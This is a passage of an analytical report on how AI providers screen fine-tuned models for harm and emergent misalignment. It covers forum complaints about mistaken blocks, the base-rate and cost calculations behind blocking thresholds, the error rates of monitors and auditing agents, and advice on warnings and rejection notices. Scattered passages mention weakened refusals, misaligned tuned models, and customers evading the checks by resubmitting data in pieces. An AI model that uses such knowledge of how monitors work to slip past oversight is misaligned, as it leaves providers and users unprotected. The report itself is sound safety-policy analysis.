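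Such drastic cleaning doesn't always work. The customer who started *Fine-tuning blocked* in October 2025 reported that nothing in the file scored above 0.001, yet OpenAI rejected it for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model. Two months earlier, another customer, who posted *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, had run the classifier on every example, with much the same outcome. This customer wrote in one place that the classifier flagged nothing and in another that it flagged hardly anything.

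The best-documented case is in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025), a research paper about training models to bend rules as sensibly as people do. The researchers asked 303 people about ten everyday situations, such as whether to take back a shirt that had arrived torn, or whether to buy flour that costs a cent more than a friend's limit. For each situation they made one training set of yes-or-no answers and another of answers with explanations. OpenAI accepted the yes-or-no sets for four situations and the explanation sets for five. It rejected the rest, evidently including the yes-or-no answers about the flour, without identifying the offending examples. Google accepted all the sets, but it may not have checked them, since its guide describes no data check.

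### Jobs that passed once and failed later

In October 2025 a customer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on questions about analysing data, each paired with a plan for answering it. The model failed OpenAI's release check. The customer then used the same seed and settings to retrain on an older dataset whose model had passed, and the new model also failed. According to a reply to the customer's post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

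The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a thread from the same month about safety tests that had crashed for several customers. The older dataset may therefore have failed because of a technical fault rather than because OpenAI had raised its standards. When a customer asked what the update had changed, the person who announced it had nothing more to share. Another customer later reported that the crashes were continuing.

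An earlier post, *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, describes two jobs that a customer ran at the same time in July 2025. Their data files were identical except that one labelled its standing instructions "system" and the other "developer". One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other. If the account is accurate, the outcome depended either on chance or on a label that has nothing to do with harm.

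Microsoft's customers have had similar surprises on Azure, its cloud service. Lin reported in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (March 2025) that the data check had begun to treat most of a file's images as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Files that had passed a month earlier now failed too. A moderator working for Microsoft replied that OpenAI had "likely" tightened its rules. The moderator was apparently guessing about how the check worked, even though Microsoft was selling the service.

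### Safety tests that crashed after training

On 12 February 2026, a customer reported that OpenAI had successfully trained a GPT-4.1 mini model but then failed the job because its own safety test broke down. The log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows 47 minutes of training, after which the service tried the test three times over at least 41 minutes. Each attempt ended in an internal error, with no finding that the model had broken any policy. Several other customers had the same failure with unrelated datasets, which they described as harmless.

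The fault returned in May. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reports three lost runs on two base models and notes that the February thread closed without an official explanation. It also asks whether the finished model was usable, since the service had created it before the test began. Withholding an untested model is reasonable, but the provider could keep it and rerun the test once the fault is fixed, so that the customer doesn't have to train again.

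The name of the broken test, refusals_v3, suggests that it measures refusals. Error messages from October 2025 mention parts of it that cover hate, illicit acts and sexual content, so it probably checks whether a tuned model still refuses requests on those subjects. OpenAI may run other tests under other names, but customers were losing finished models because of this one, and it was probably poor at detecting emergent misalignment even when it worked.

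### What the blocks cost customers

When a fine-tuning job is blocked, the training fee is usually the customer's smallest loss. In mid-2026, thomas11 complained in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* that OpenAI had blocked a $500 job for harassment. The training data taught a small programming language and, according to the customer, contained no negative words. OpenAI's support chatbot later said the company had never taken the money because the job had failed. Microsoft also doesn't charge for models that fail its harm checks.

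Customers can also lose the work they put into a dataset. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) describes trying to train GPT-4o on Azure with conversations that included dialogue from films and television. Microsoft's data check rejected the file for violence. Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's classifier flagged but got the same error, which didn't list the offending rows. Someone replying in *Fine-tuning blocked* wrote that customers can't sensibly invest time and money in a dataset that OpenAI may reject a month later.

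Customers also lose time waiting. In the 2024 thread, one customer who had asked OpenAI to exempt a dataset was still waiting for an answer almost three weeks later. According to another post, two OpenAI teams had not replied for a month. After the blocked job, thomas11's new jobs were stuck at the file check for a week.

Cleaning a file until it passes can leave the customer with a worse model. One customer in the 2024 thread was training a classifier and found that OpenAI sometimes accepted part of the data but rejected a stratified sample, which represents each category in a fixed proportion. If only the mild examples pass, the model is not trained on the cases it is supposed to recognise. This trial and error also does not necessarily make the data safer, because the customer removes whatever triggers the filter and may leave real mistakes in place.

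Some legitimate work needs data that looks harmful. Ayala (2025) reports in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's check flagged 70 of the violent examples a classifier had to learn from. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't cover training. Ayala asked about extending it and seems to have received no answer.

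Other complaints come from people working in medicine and politics. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, posted in December 2023, a healthcare worker reported that OpenAI had flagged training examples based on scientific papers, though its public classifier had not. *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal* describes a customer's failure to train a therapy assistant on prompts that ChatGPT answered well. Another customer, with a file of election campaign emails, concluded that OpenAI would reject anything political. A computer security firm that wanted to train a model to recognise phishing emails would presumably have similar trouble, though none of these posts comes from such a firm.

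Some evidence for this pattern comes from outside the forums. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that violence accounted for 81.5% of the content that OpenAI's public classifier flagged, including a good deal of educational, historical and news material. Yet OpenAI says in its description of the classifier that neutral depictions of violence in context are acceptable. The data check for fine-tuning evidently works differently, so it may not share this fault, but the complaints suggest that it does.

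The experience of thomas11 suggests that the bookkeeping firm could face the same problems even though its file contains only code. The firm could spend weeks disputing a harassment finding while the provider did not flag its insecure database queries.

### What the posts cannot show

Customers whose jobs succeed rarely write about it. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on two ordinary public datasets around June 2025, for $17.42 and $37.95. Both models became available, and according to its log, one job passed OpenAI's usage-policy tests within an hour of starting. That job is on record only because it was part of a study. OpenAI's customers have trained hundreds of thousands of models, so a few dozen complaints are almost no evidence of the overall rate of mistaken blocks. Many mistaken blocks may also go unreported. For example, thomas11 had ignored several earlier blocks because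 those jobs cost only about $5 each.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the data, and customers can be wrong about it. In autumn 2024, wguo6358 said in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* that OpenAI had wrongly rejected almost 80% of a set of industrial photographs. The customer later realised that some of the photographs contained human faces, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. But the OpenAI employee who looked into the case agreed that the system sometimes blocks images incorrectly.

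Harmless data also doesn't prove that a block was a mistake, because the release check tests the model. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*, a customer reports training GPT-4o on 1,000 replies without difficulty, then using the same replies in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The data passed, but OpenAI blocked the finished model. This baffled the customer, but a different training method can produce a model that behaves differently. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so even the block on thomas11's model may have been correct.

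For the same reason, these cases are a poor guide to how a check for emergent misalignment would perform. The customers were complaining about filters for harmful subjects and, probably, tests of refusals. A check based on a model's answers to ordinary questions would make different mistakes and might block different customers.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have published error rates or appeal figures for its fine-tuning checks. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* says that its moderation produces false positives on the Playground, a web page for trying out models, but gives no rate. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI employee wished for "better precision" in identifying harmful datasets. The employee also said that OpenAI grants exceptions to trusted customers after reviewing what they plan to do, but does not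 sell them.

Microsoft records whether each tuned model passed, so it could publish the share it blocks without revealing anyone's data. To learn how many of those blocks were wrong, it would need customers' permission to have people examine a sample of the blocked models and their training files.

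## Calculating the cost of blocking legitimate models

If broadly misaligned models are rare, most of the models a provider blocks will be harmless, even if its test is good. Blocking them can still be right when a misaligned model could do serious harm. But a single flag is usually a better reason to test a model further or limit its use than to refuse it outright.

### Why most flagged models are harmless

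Suppose a provider trains 10,000 customer models and 50 of them are broadly misaligned, a base rate of 0.5%. The provider's release check detects 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a base rate for real customers.

The check flags 30 of the 50 misaligned models and about 100 (1%) of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only 23% of the flagged models are misaligned. If 0.1% of models are misaligned instead of 0.5%, the check flags 6 of 10 misaligned models and still flags about 100 harmless ones, so only 6% of the flagged models are misaligned.

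In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of misaligned models that the test detects and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags:

share of flagged models that are misaligned = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

When b is small, reducing false positives helps more than detecting more misaligned models. In the 0.5% example, a test that detected every misaligned model would raise the share from 23% to only 33%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 75%.

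The table repeats the calculation with two sets of measured error rates. One is for Egler and colleagues' auditing agent when it uses all its tools. The other is for the monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, which predicts misalignment from a model's internal activity.

| Test | Base rate | Misaligned models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of flagged models that are misaligned |
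|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative test (detects 60%, wrongly flags 1%) | 0.5% | 30 of 50 | 100 | 23% |
| Illustrative test | 0.1% | 6 of 10 | 100 | 6% |
| Auditing agent (56.2%, 1%) | 0.5% | 28 of 50 | 100 | 22% |
| Auditing agent | 0.1% | 6 of 10 | 100 | 5% |
| Internal monitor (98.2%, 2%) | 0.5% | 49 of 50 | 199 | 20% |
| Internal monitor | 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 200 | 5% |

The monitor looked far better in the laboratory, where 213 of its 218 flags were correct. But 217 of the 468 checkpoints in that test were dangerous, a much higher share than any provider is likely to see. The test may have overstated its false positive rate, though, because all five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. In a separate comparison of harmful and harmless data on the same subject, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones. With those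 error rates and a base rate of 0.5%, about a third of its flags would be correct.

The auditing agent would probably do worse on honest customers' models. Combining ten audits gave a detection rate of 49.4% with no false positives, but a test with no false alarms in 100 audits could still have an actual false positive rate of 3%. At that rate, if 0.5% of all models were misaligned, only about 8% of flagged models would be.

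### The blocking rule

A provider deciding whether to block a model has to compare two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that this particular model is misaligned, given everything the provider knows about it. Let C be the cost of blocking the model if it is harmless, including the customer's wasted work, and L the expected harm of releasing it if it is misaligned. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C, and releasing has an expected cost of p·L. Blocking is therefore better when

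p·L > (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

If blocking a legitimate model does as much harm as releasing a misaligned one, the provider should block only models that are more likely than not to be misaligned. If releasing a misaligned model does 99 times as much harm, the provider should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being misaligned.

Banks face the same choice with card payments. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can sensibly refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% if it is legitimate but loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds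 about 4%.

Doctors use an equivalent rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the blocking rule.

The next table applies the rule to four tuned models, with invented costs.

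| Tuned model | C | L | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document sorter | $2,000 | $1,000 | 67% |
| Bookkeeping firm's assistant | $10,000 | $100,000 | 9% |
| Agent that can spend money | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| Public medical chatbot | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |

The document sorter only assigns files to folders, so it has little opportunity to do harm. The medical chatbot's figure is based on an assumed 50,000 conversations before anyone notices a problem, with dangerous advice in one in 1,000. If one in ten users who receive this advice follows it, five people are harmed, at an assumed cost of $400,000 each.

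If the base rate is 0.5%, p is 23% for a model that the illustrative test flags. The provider should then release the sorter and block the other three, even though more than three-quarters of the models it blocks will be harmless. If the base rate is 0.1%, p is 6%, and the provider should release the bookkeeping assistant too.

If all 10,000 models were like the bookkeeping assistant, blocking the flagged ones would cost about $1 million because some of them are harmless. It would prevent $3 million of harm at the higher base rate but only $600,000 at the lower one. A provider that doesn't know its base rate can't tell whether blocking would prevent more harm than it costs.

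Nor can it simply take p from a forecasting tool such as Chen and colleagues' method. Its probabilities were fairly accurate on the test cases, but about 22% of those cases turned out badly. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a different base rate, which is easiest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p):

corrected odds = forecast odds × (odds at the new base rate) / (odds at the old base rate)

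If the real base rate is 0.5%, a forecast of 50% becomes about 1.8%, and a forecast of 90% becomes about 14%. This correction assumes that real misaligned and harmless cases resemble those in the test and differ only in how common they are. Honest customers' data may not resemble the test data.

### A quick test followed by a full one

A provider can reduce false positives by running a quick test on every model and then a more expensive full test on the flagged ones. Suppose the quick test costs $1, detects 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The full test costs $200, detects 80% and wrongly flags 2%. The table shows the results for 10,000 models at a base rate of 0.5%, again with invented figures.

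| Procedure | Misaligned models blocked | Harmless models blocked | Share of blocked models that are misaligned | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 40 of 50 | 199 | 17% | $2 million |
| Quick test, then full test if flagged | 36 of 50 | 10 | 78% | about $119,000 |

The combined procedure misses four more misaligned models but blocks 189 fewer harmless ones, at about 6% of the cost. Its weakness is that models that pass the quick test never receive the full one. The quick test should therefore detect nearly all misaligned models, even if it flags many harmless ones.

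Egler and colleagues' $1 audit does not meet this requirement. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 40.4% of malicious jobs, so about 20 of the 50 misaligned models would reach the full test and the provider would block about 16.

The internal monitor is a better candidate, and its developers propose using it to decide which checkpoints need a behavioural test. It runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and needs neither written answers nor an AI judge. But it must be calibrated for the kind of model and training it will monitor. Calibrated on smaller models, the version in the table missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After recalibration on that model, it missed 16%. A provider that added a new base model without recalibrating could approve misaligned models, believing it had tested them.

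The 78% figure also holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that medical vocabulary can trigger false alarms in both, as it did when the auditing agent mistook protein research for false medical information. If the full test wrongly flags half of the harmless models that the quick test flagged, the provider blocks about 250 of them instead of 10. Only 13% of blocked models are then misaligned, and most of the harm falls on customers with unusual but sound data.

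Overlap in what the two tests miss matters more if the provider blocks any model that fails either test. Together, the tests would miss only one of the 50 misaligned models if their mistakes were unrelated, but five if the full test missed every model that the quick one missed.

It therefore helps to combine tests that work differently. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared several combinations at a 1% false positive rate. A single guard model, which classifies text as harmful or safe, detected 38.8% of misalignment on average, and a group of guard models detected 37.0%. Adding two detectors that flag unusual text or unusual internal activity raised the figure to 44.8%. A provider would probably gain more from combining a reading of a model's answers to ordinary questions with a measurement of its internal activity than from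 having two AI judges read the same answers.

### Choosing among five responses

The blocking rule only lets a provider block or release a model, but the provider can also release it with a warning, restrict its use, or have a person review it. Similarly, according to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, doctors do nothing when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat without further tests when it is above a higher one, and investigate when it is in between.

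For the bookkeeping assistant, suppose a warning costs the firm $100 in staff time and prevents 20% of the harm. Restricting the assistant to the firm's own programmers costs $1,500 and prevents 70% of the harm. A human review costs $2,500, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless models and misses 20% of misaligned ones. The table gives the expected cost of each response, and the last column shows when that response is the cheapest of the five.

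| Response | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if the model is misaligned | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $0 | $100,000 | below 0.5% |
| Release with a warning | $100 | $80,000 | 0.5% to 2.7% |
| Restricted use | $1,500 | $30,000 | 2.7% to 14% |
| Human review | $2,700 | $22,500 | 14% to 24% |
| Refusal | $10,000 | $0 | above 24% |

If the provider has only two possible responses, it should refuse the assistant at 9%, but if it has five, it should refuse only above 24%, because below that a milder response prevents enough of the harm.

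At a base rate of 0.5%, a model that passes the illustrative test has a 0.2% chance of being misaligned, so the provider should release it. A flag raises the chance to 23%, which calls for human review. If the base rate is 0.1%, a flagged model has a 6% chance of being misaligned, and the provider need only restrict its use. A model that fails both the quick and the full test has a 78% chance, and the provider should refuse it.

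The ranges would differ for other models. The medical chatbot exists to serve the public, so restricting it to staff would cost nearly as much as refusing it. A restriction could work very well for the agent that spends money. A spending limit that cut the possible harm from $200,000 to $10,000 would raise the blocking threshold from 5% to 50%. The document sorter hardly justifies anything stronger than a warning.

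Human review is worth its cost only if the reviewers are accurate. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human auditors looking for sabotage in records of AI safety research, a different task, flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 harmless ones. With similar error rates, reviewing the bookkeeping assistant would cost more than restricting it, whatever the value of p.

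A refusal does less damage if the provider offers a substitute, such as the safe earlier checkpoints in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. If such a checkpoint reduced the cost of a mistaken block from $10,000 to $1,000, the simple two-response threshold would fall from 9% to 1%, and the provider could justify being much stricter.

### Harm that has no price

The rule doesn't require setting a dollar value on a client's ruin or a patient's death, which many people would object to, especially when the victim never agreed to the risk. Elkan notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and the threshold depends only on how many times worse L is than C. A provider can estimate that ratio by asking how many harmless models it would block to stop one dangerous one. If it would block up to 99, the threshold is 1%.

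Doctors make such judgements without pricing anything. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. The same doctor would want to be almost certain that a suspicious lung lesion was cancer before starting chemotherapy.

A rough estimate of L is often enough to decide whether to block a model. If p is 6% for the medical chatbot, blocking it is right as long as L is above about $330,000. People who disagree about whether the expected harm is $1 million or $10 million should still make the same decision.

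The objection is stronger against adding up everyone's gains and losses. Someone could reasonably believe that convenience for many customers never justifies a serious risk to a stranger. A provider that accepted this could set a fixed maximum p for uses such as medical advice, regardless of how much the customer loses from blocking. The maximum would have to be above zero, because no available test can reduce p to zero and the provider would otherwise have to refuse every medical model.

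### Whose losses the provider counts

In medicine, the patient usually suffers both the side effects of unnecessary treatment and the consequences of going untreated, so Djulbegovic and colleagues can adjust the threshold to the patient's own values. With a tuned model, the customer bears most of the loss from a mistaken block, the customer's users bear much of the harm from a mistaken release, and the provider makes the decision.

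Suppose that blocking the bookkeeping assistant would cost the provider $500 in lost fees. Releasing a misaligned version would cost it an expected $2,000, because its contract makes the firm responsible for most claims and many injured clients would never trace the harm to the provider. The provider's threshold for blocking is then 20%, compared with 9% when everyone's losses are counted. If p is 15%, the provider expects to lose less by releasing the assistant, although blocking it would be better overall.

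The provider's incentives can also make it too cautious. If it feared a scandal that would cost it $50,000, its threshold would fall to 1%. It would then block many harmless models, since the months spent preparing the data are the customers' loss and not its own. The complaints on OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums are consistent with such overcaution.

Making the provider pay for more of the harm would correct its blocking threshold only if it also bore more of the cost of mistaken blocks. If it had to compensate injured clients but owed nothing to customers it wrongly turned away, it would have good reason to refuse almost any model that looked unusual.

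## Warning customers and explaining a rejection

The fine-tuning guides from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google don't warn that narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, and providers tell customers whose models are rejected little more than the category of harm. Providers could easily write a better warning, but explaining a rejection is harder because often nobody can trace emergent misalignment to particular training examples. Providers would usually help customers more by showing them some of the model's bad answers and offering a safer way to retrain than by telling them to fix the data.

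### What the notices contain

| Check | Reason given | Advice in the notice or guide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, data | Too many examples break its policies, or the file tries to produce outputs that would | None in the notice |
| OpenAI, release | Categories that failed | Retrain with those categories in mind |
| Microsoft, data | Harm types | "Please fix the data and try again" |
| Microsoft, release | Harm types | Review the data and resubmit |
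| Amazon Bedrock, data for Anthropic's model | Possible conflict with Anthropic's licence terms | "Please contact support" |

A customer could solve the first of the two problems given as reasons in OpenAI's data notice by deleting examples, but perhaps not the second. The customer can't tell which one applies from the notice quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. *Fine-tuning blocked* shows that by October 2025 OpenAI had added the phrase "unsafe training file" but kept the same two reasons.

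OpenAI gives more detail after training. A customer can look up the job's event log, where entries labelled `moderation_checks` list the result for each category and what OpenAI did about it. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to retrain, and points customers to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, for ideas on what data to add. This could help a customer whose model failed for hate, but it is less useful to one whose model failed in the vaguely defined "advice" category.

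Microsoft's sample messages list only harm types, but its real notices seem designed to give line numbers too. The one Ayala received in February 2025 reported 70 violent examples and had a heading for the line numbers of some of them, but no numbers followed. Cohen's notice, from four months earlier, had a similar heading and also identified no lines. The forum may have dropped some text, but Cohen complained at the time that Microsoft didn't show which rows caused the problem.

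AWS evidently checks some training data, although its fine-tuning guide doesn't mention this. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* reproduces the notice for jobs whose materials are "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". The customer learns whose rules it may have broken, but not which rule, and has to ask AWS about another company's policy. Microsoft's customers have had the same difficulty with OpenAI's rules. Lin, for example, found that a moderator could only guess why image files had stopped passing the checks.

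### Warnings in the documentation

Thinking Machines Lab comes closest to describing the problem. In its grants announcement, the company says that narrow fine-tuning can sometimes change behaviour far outside the trained task, and names emergent misalignment as an example. But the announcement is for researchers seeking funding. Developers are more likely to read the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), in which the company asks them to run their own safety evaluations but doesn't mention the effect. It also advises against medical or legal use without further fine-tuning, validation in that field and human oversight. This is sensible for accuracy, but a health company could easily conclude that fine-tuning makes a model safer, even though training on wrong medical answers is one of the more reliable ways to misalign it.

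Of the documents written for customers, Microsoft's transparency note comes closest to warning about emergent misalignment. Microsoft warns that a model trained on sports may struggle with other topics, that noisy or outdated data can lead to harmful results, and that a tuned model may give unexpected answers the customer can't explain. It tells customers to monitor the outputs and give their own users clear guidance. Customers who already knew about emergent misalignment could read it into these warnings, but others would expect a model that was ignorant or repeated stereotypes, because those are the examples Microsoft gives.

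In the same note, Microsoft gives a more specific caution about GPT-5.4. It names two kinds of harmful output the model is more likely to produce, says that one of them arises when the model summarises text, and tells customers to review their filters before launch and monitor the model afterwards. A caution about narrow fine-tuning could follow the same pattern.

Google's guides don't help much. Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini lists limits on dataset size and one known issue, with structured output. For Gemma, its family of open-weight models, Google warns that a model tuned too far can lose other important capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends testing an application on a wide range of inputs, checking whether it stays on topic, and having people review generated code. A bookkeeping firm that did all this might well discover that its assistant was misaligned, but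 the advice doesn't identify fine-tuning as a reason to check.

Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers probably don't know that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. They were writing mainly about lost refusals and didn't survey anyone, but the documentation makes their view easy to believe.

### How people respond to warnings

People are much more likely to act on a warning that interrupts them. For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory study. Of those whose browser blocked the fake site with a warning, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a passive warning that left the page usable, and a paragraph in a transparency note is even more passive.

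Interruptions work less well when they are frequent or usually wrong. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how users of Chrome and Firefox responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Warnings about encryption certificates often appear on harmless sites, and users clicked through 33% of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. One possible reason for the gap between the browsers is that Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, so Chrome's users saw the same warning more often.

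Doctors show the same pattern. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about prescriptions. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit.

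If a provider interrupted every customer with a warning and 0.5% of tuned models were misaligned, 199 of every 200 warnings would go to customers whose models were fine, and customers would soon learn to click past them. If it warned only customers whose models failed the illustrative release check from the cost calculation, about 130 in 10,000 would see a warning. Most of those warnings would still be false alarms, but few customers would see them often enough to get used to them.

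None of these studies involved companies that train models, so their percentages probably don't apply to them. A person who sees a phishing warning can comply by closing the page, whereas the bookkeeping firm would have to review fifteen years of code. In *Effects of cost and social influence on warning compliance*, Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989) gave people a chemistry task with a warning to wear protective equipment, and far more of them complied when the equipment was nearby. A fine-tuning service could make compliance similarly easy by putting a button next to the warning to retrain the model with safe examples mixed in.

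### What to tell the customer, and when

The customer can still easily change its data before upload. A warning then should describe the danger with a concrete example, such as a coding assistant that recommends a crime, because "unexpected outputs" could mean almost anything. It should say that training on wrong advice appears riskier than training on buggy code. It should also ask for a manageable check, such as having someone review 100 randomly chosen examples. If 5% of the archive was bad and the reviewer recognised bad code on sight, the chance of missing every bad example would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The review might take a day or two, and the customer would learn roughly how bad its archive is.

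After training, the customer needs the test results, even if the model passes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the measured effect of fine-tuning can change with the safety benchmark and with the evaluator that scores the answers. Telling the customer only that the model passed is therefore not very informative. The provider should also name the test and the evaluator, give the number of answers and the base model's result, and list any important subjects it didn't test.

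The last useful time to warn a customer is when a model is about to reach new people. The bookkeeping firm's assistant became much more dangerous once clients could use it for general help. A provider can't see every such change, but it can ask at deployment who will use the model. Microsoft's automatic deployment skips this step. On Tinker, the obvious time to ask is when the customer downloads the model.

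A provider may also discover a fault in a model that people are already using. For a different problem, suspected misuse of GPT-5, OpenAI first returns an error and emails a warning, then cuts off the organisation's access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A week would give the bookkeeping firm time to move its clients to the base model, but it would be too long to leave a medical chatbot recommending dangerous doses.

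### When no single example is at fault

Advising a customer to fix the data is useful when a few examples are bad and the customer can find them. In the original insecure-code experiment, all 6,000 examples were bad, so deleting a few would not have solved the problem.

Researchers call the effect of one training example its influence. If m(D) is the rate of misaligned answers after training on dataset D, the influence of example z is

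influence of z = m(D) − m(D without z)

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after that training. If all 6,000 examples had contributed equally, deleting one would lower the rate by about 0.003 percentage points. A test of 400 answers has a standard error of about 2 points at a 20% rate, some 600 times that effect. The effects don't add up evenly, though. Wang and colleagues found little misalignment until a substantial share of the data was bad, so a customer could delete hundreds of bad examples and see no improvement.

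Some methods estimate a training example's influence without retraining the model each time. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a well-known one to modern machine learning. These methods can rank examples, which would at least give a reviewer a starting point. But some examples will rank highest even if none is much worse than the rest, and a customer would naturally assume that the first twenty caused the problem. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the effect of an individual data point is hard to predict in advance.

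Describing a pattern is more realistic. A provider could tell the bookkeeping firm that many replies paste user input into database queries, and the firm's programmers could then search the whole archive for the same mistake. Chen and colleagues' forecasting agent writes roughly this kind of report. But when they used it to help clean real chat data, they saw no clear improvement, so a provider shouldn't promise that removing the pattern will fix the model.

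### Categories, sample answers and retraining

Telling a customer which category its model failed is easy and reveals little about the test, but it can mislead. If the assistant recommended tax fraud and the provider reported a failure for "illicit" content, the firm would search its code for anything illegal, find nothing, and probably decide that the check was broken.

Sample answers are more convincing because the firm doesn't need to understand emergent misalignment to see that its assistant shouldn't recommend fraud. Samples also let a customer spot a false alarm, such as when a judge mistakes a fiction model's storytelling for malice. But a customer may train the model to answer those particular questions well without changing its other behavior. The provider should therefore show only a few samples and retest with different questions.

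Of these options, only the offer of safer retraining doesn't require the customer to diagnose anything. Kaczér and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment can be hard to detect from the training data alone, so it makes little sense to leave the repair to a customer who has only that data. The offer should still come with an explanation, because a health company that accepted it without seeing any of the model's answers might not realise that its medical data was wrong.

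The provider first has to rule out its own mistakes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a model failed even though an earlier model trained on the same older dataset had passed. OpenAI then rolled out an update. That customer could have spent weeks repairing sound data. A notice should show whether the model failed the test or the test crashed, as the log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* does.

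### Detail that could help an attacker

Customers who want a harmful model also receive these notices. Exact pass marks would show them how badly a model can behave and still pass, and a ranked list of examples would show them what to disguise. Providers therefore have good reason to withhold the full set of questions and the scores of individual examples.

The risk that an explanation will help customers evade the checks is a weaker reason to withhold everything than to withhold some details. Determined customers can learn a lot by resubmitting a file in pieces, as several people on OpenAI's forum did out of frustration. Secrecy slows them down, but it hurts honest customers more, because they have a business to run and may give up. Showing a customer a couple of the model's bad answers to ordinary questions reveals little, since researchers have published many such questions. The provider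 can limit how often a customer resubmits, and give fuller reports to businesses whose identity and purpose it has checked.

### Reasons and complaints under EU law

Article 17 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that customers provide. If a service removes a customer's information, or suspends all or part of its service, because the information is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the customer a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual rule and why it applies, and how to challenge the decision. It must be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which leaves some room to withhold details that would compromise a safety test.

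Article 17 could plausibly apply to a rejected training file, because the Act's recitals mention cloud computing as an example of hosting, businesses count as customers, and OpenAI's notice expressly relies on its usage policies. If the Article does apply, the notice looks inadequate, because it gives alternative reasons for the rejection and no way to complain. A provider could reply that declining to train on a file is different from removing it or suspending a service.

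A tuned model is less clearly information that the customer provided. The customer supplied the examples, but the provider trained the model, mostly from parameters the customer had never seen. A customer could answer that its data changed those parameters and that the provider stores the result on the customer's behalf. If the provider blocks the model because of its answers, without finding anything wrong in the file, it is also less clear that the decision concerns information the customer provided.

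Article 20 gives customers a right to complain, but only against online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread information to the public at a customer's request. A website where customers publish tuned models for anyone to use might qualify, unless the company running it is small enough to be exempt, but a private coding assistant wouldn't. Platforms must accept complaints for free for at least six months, and can't decide them by automated means alone.

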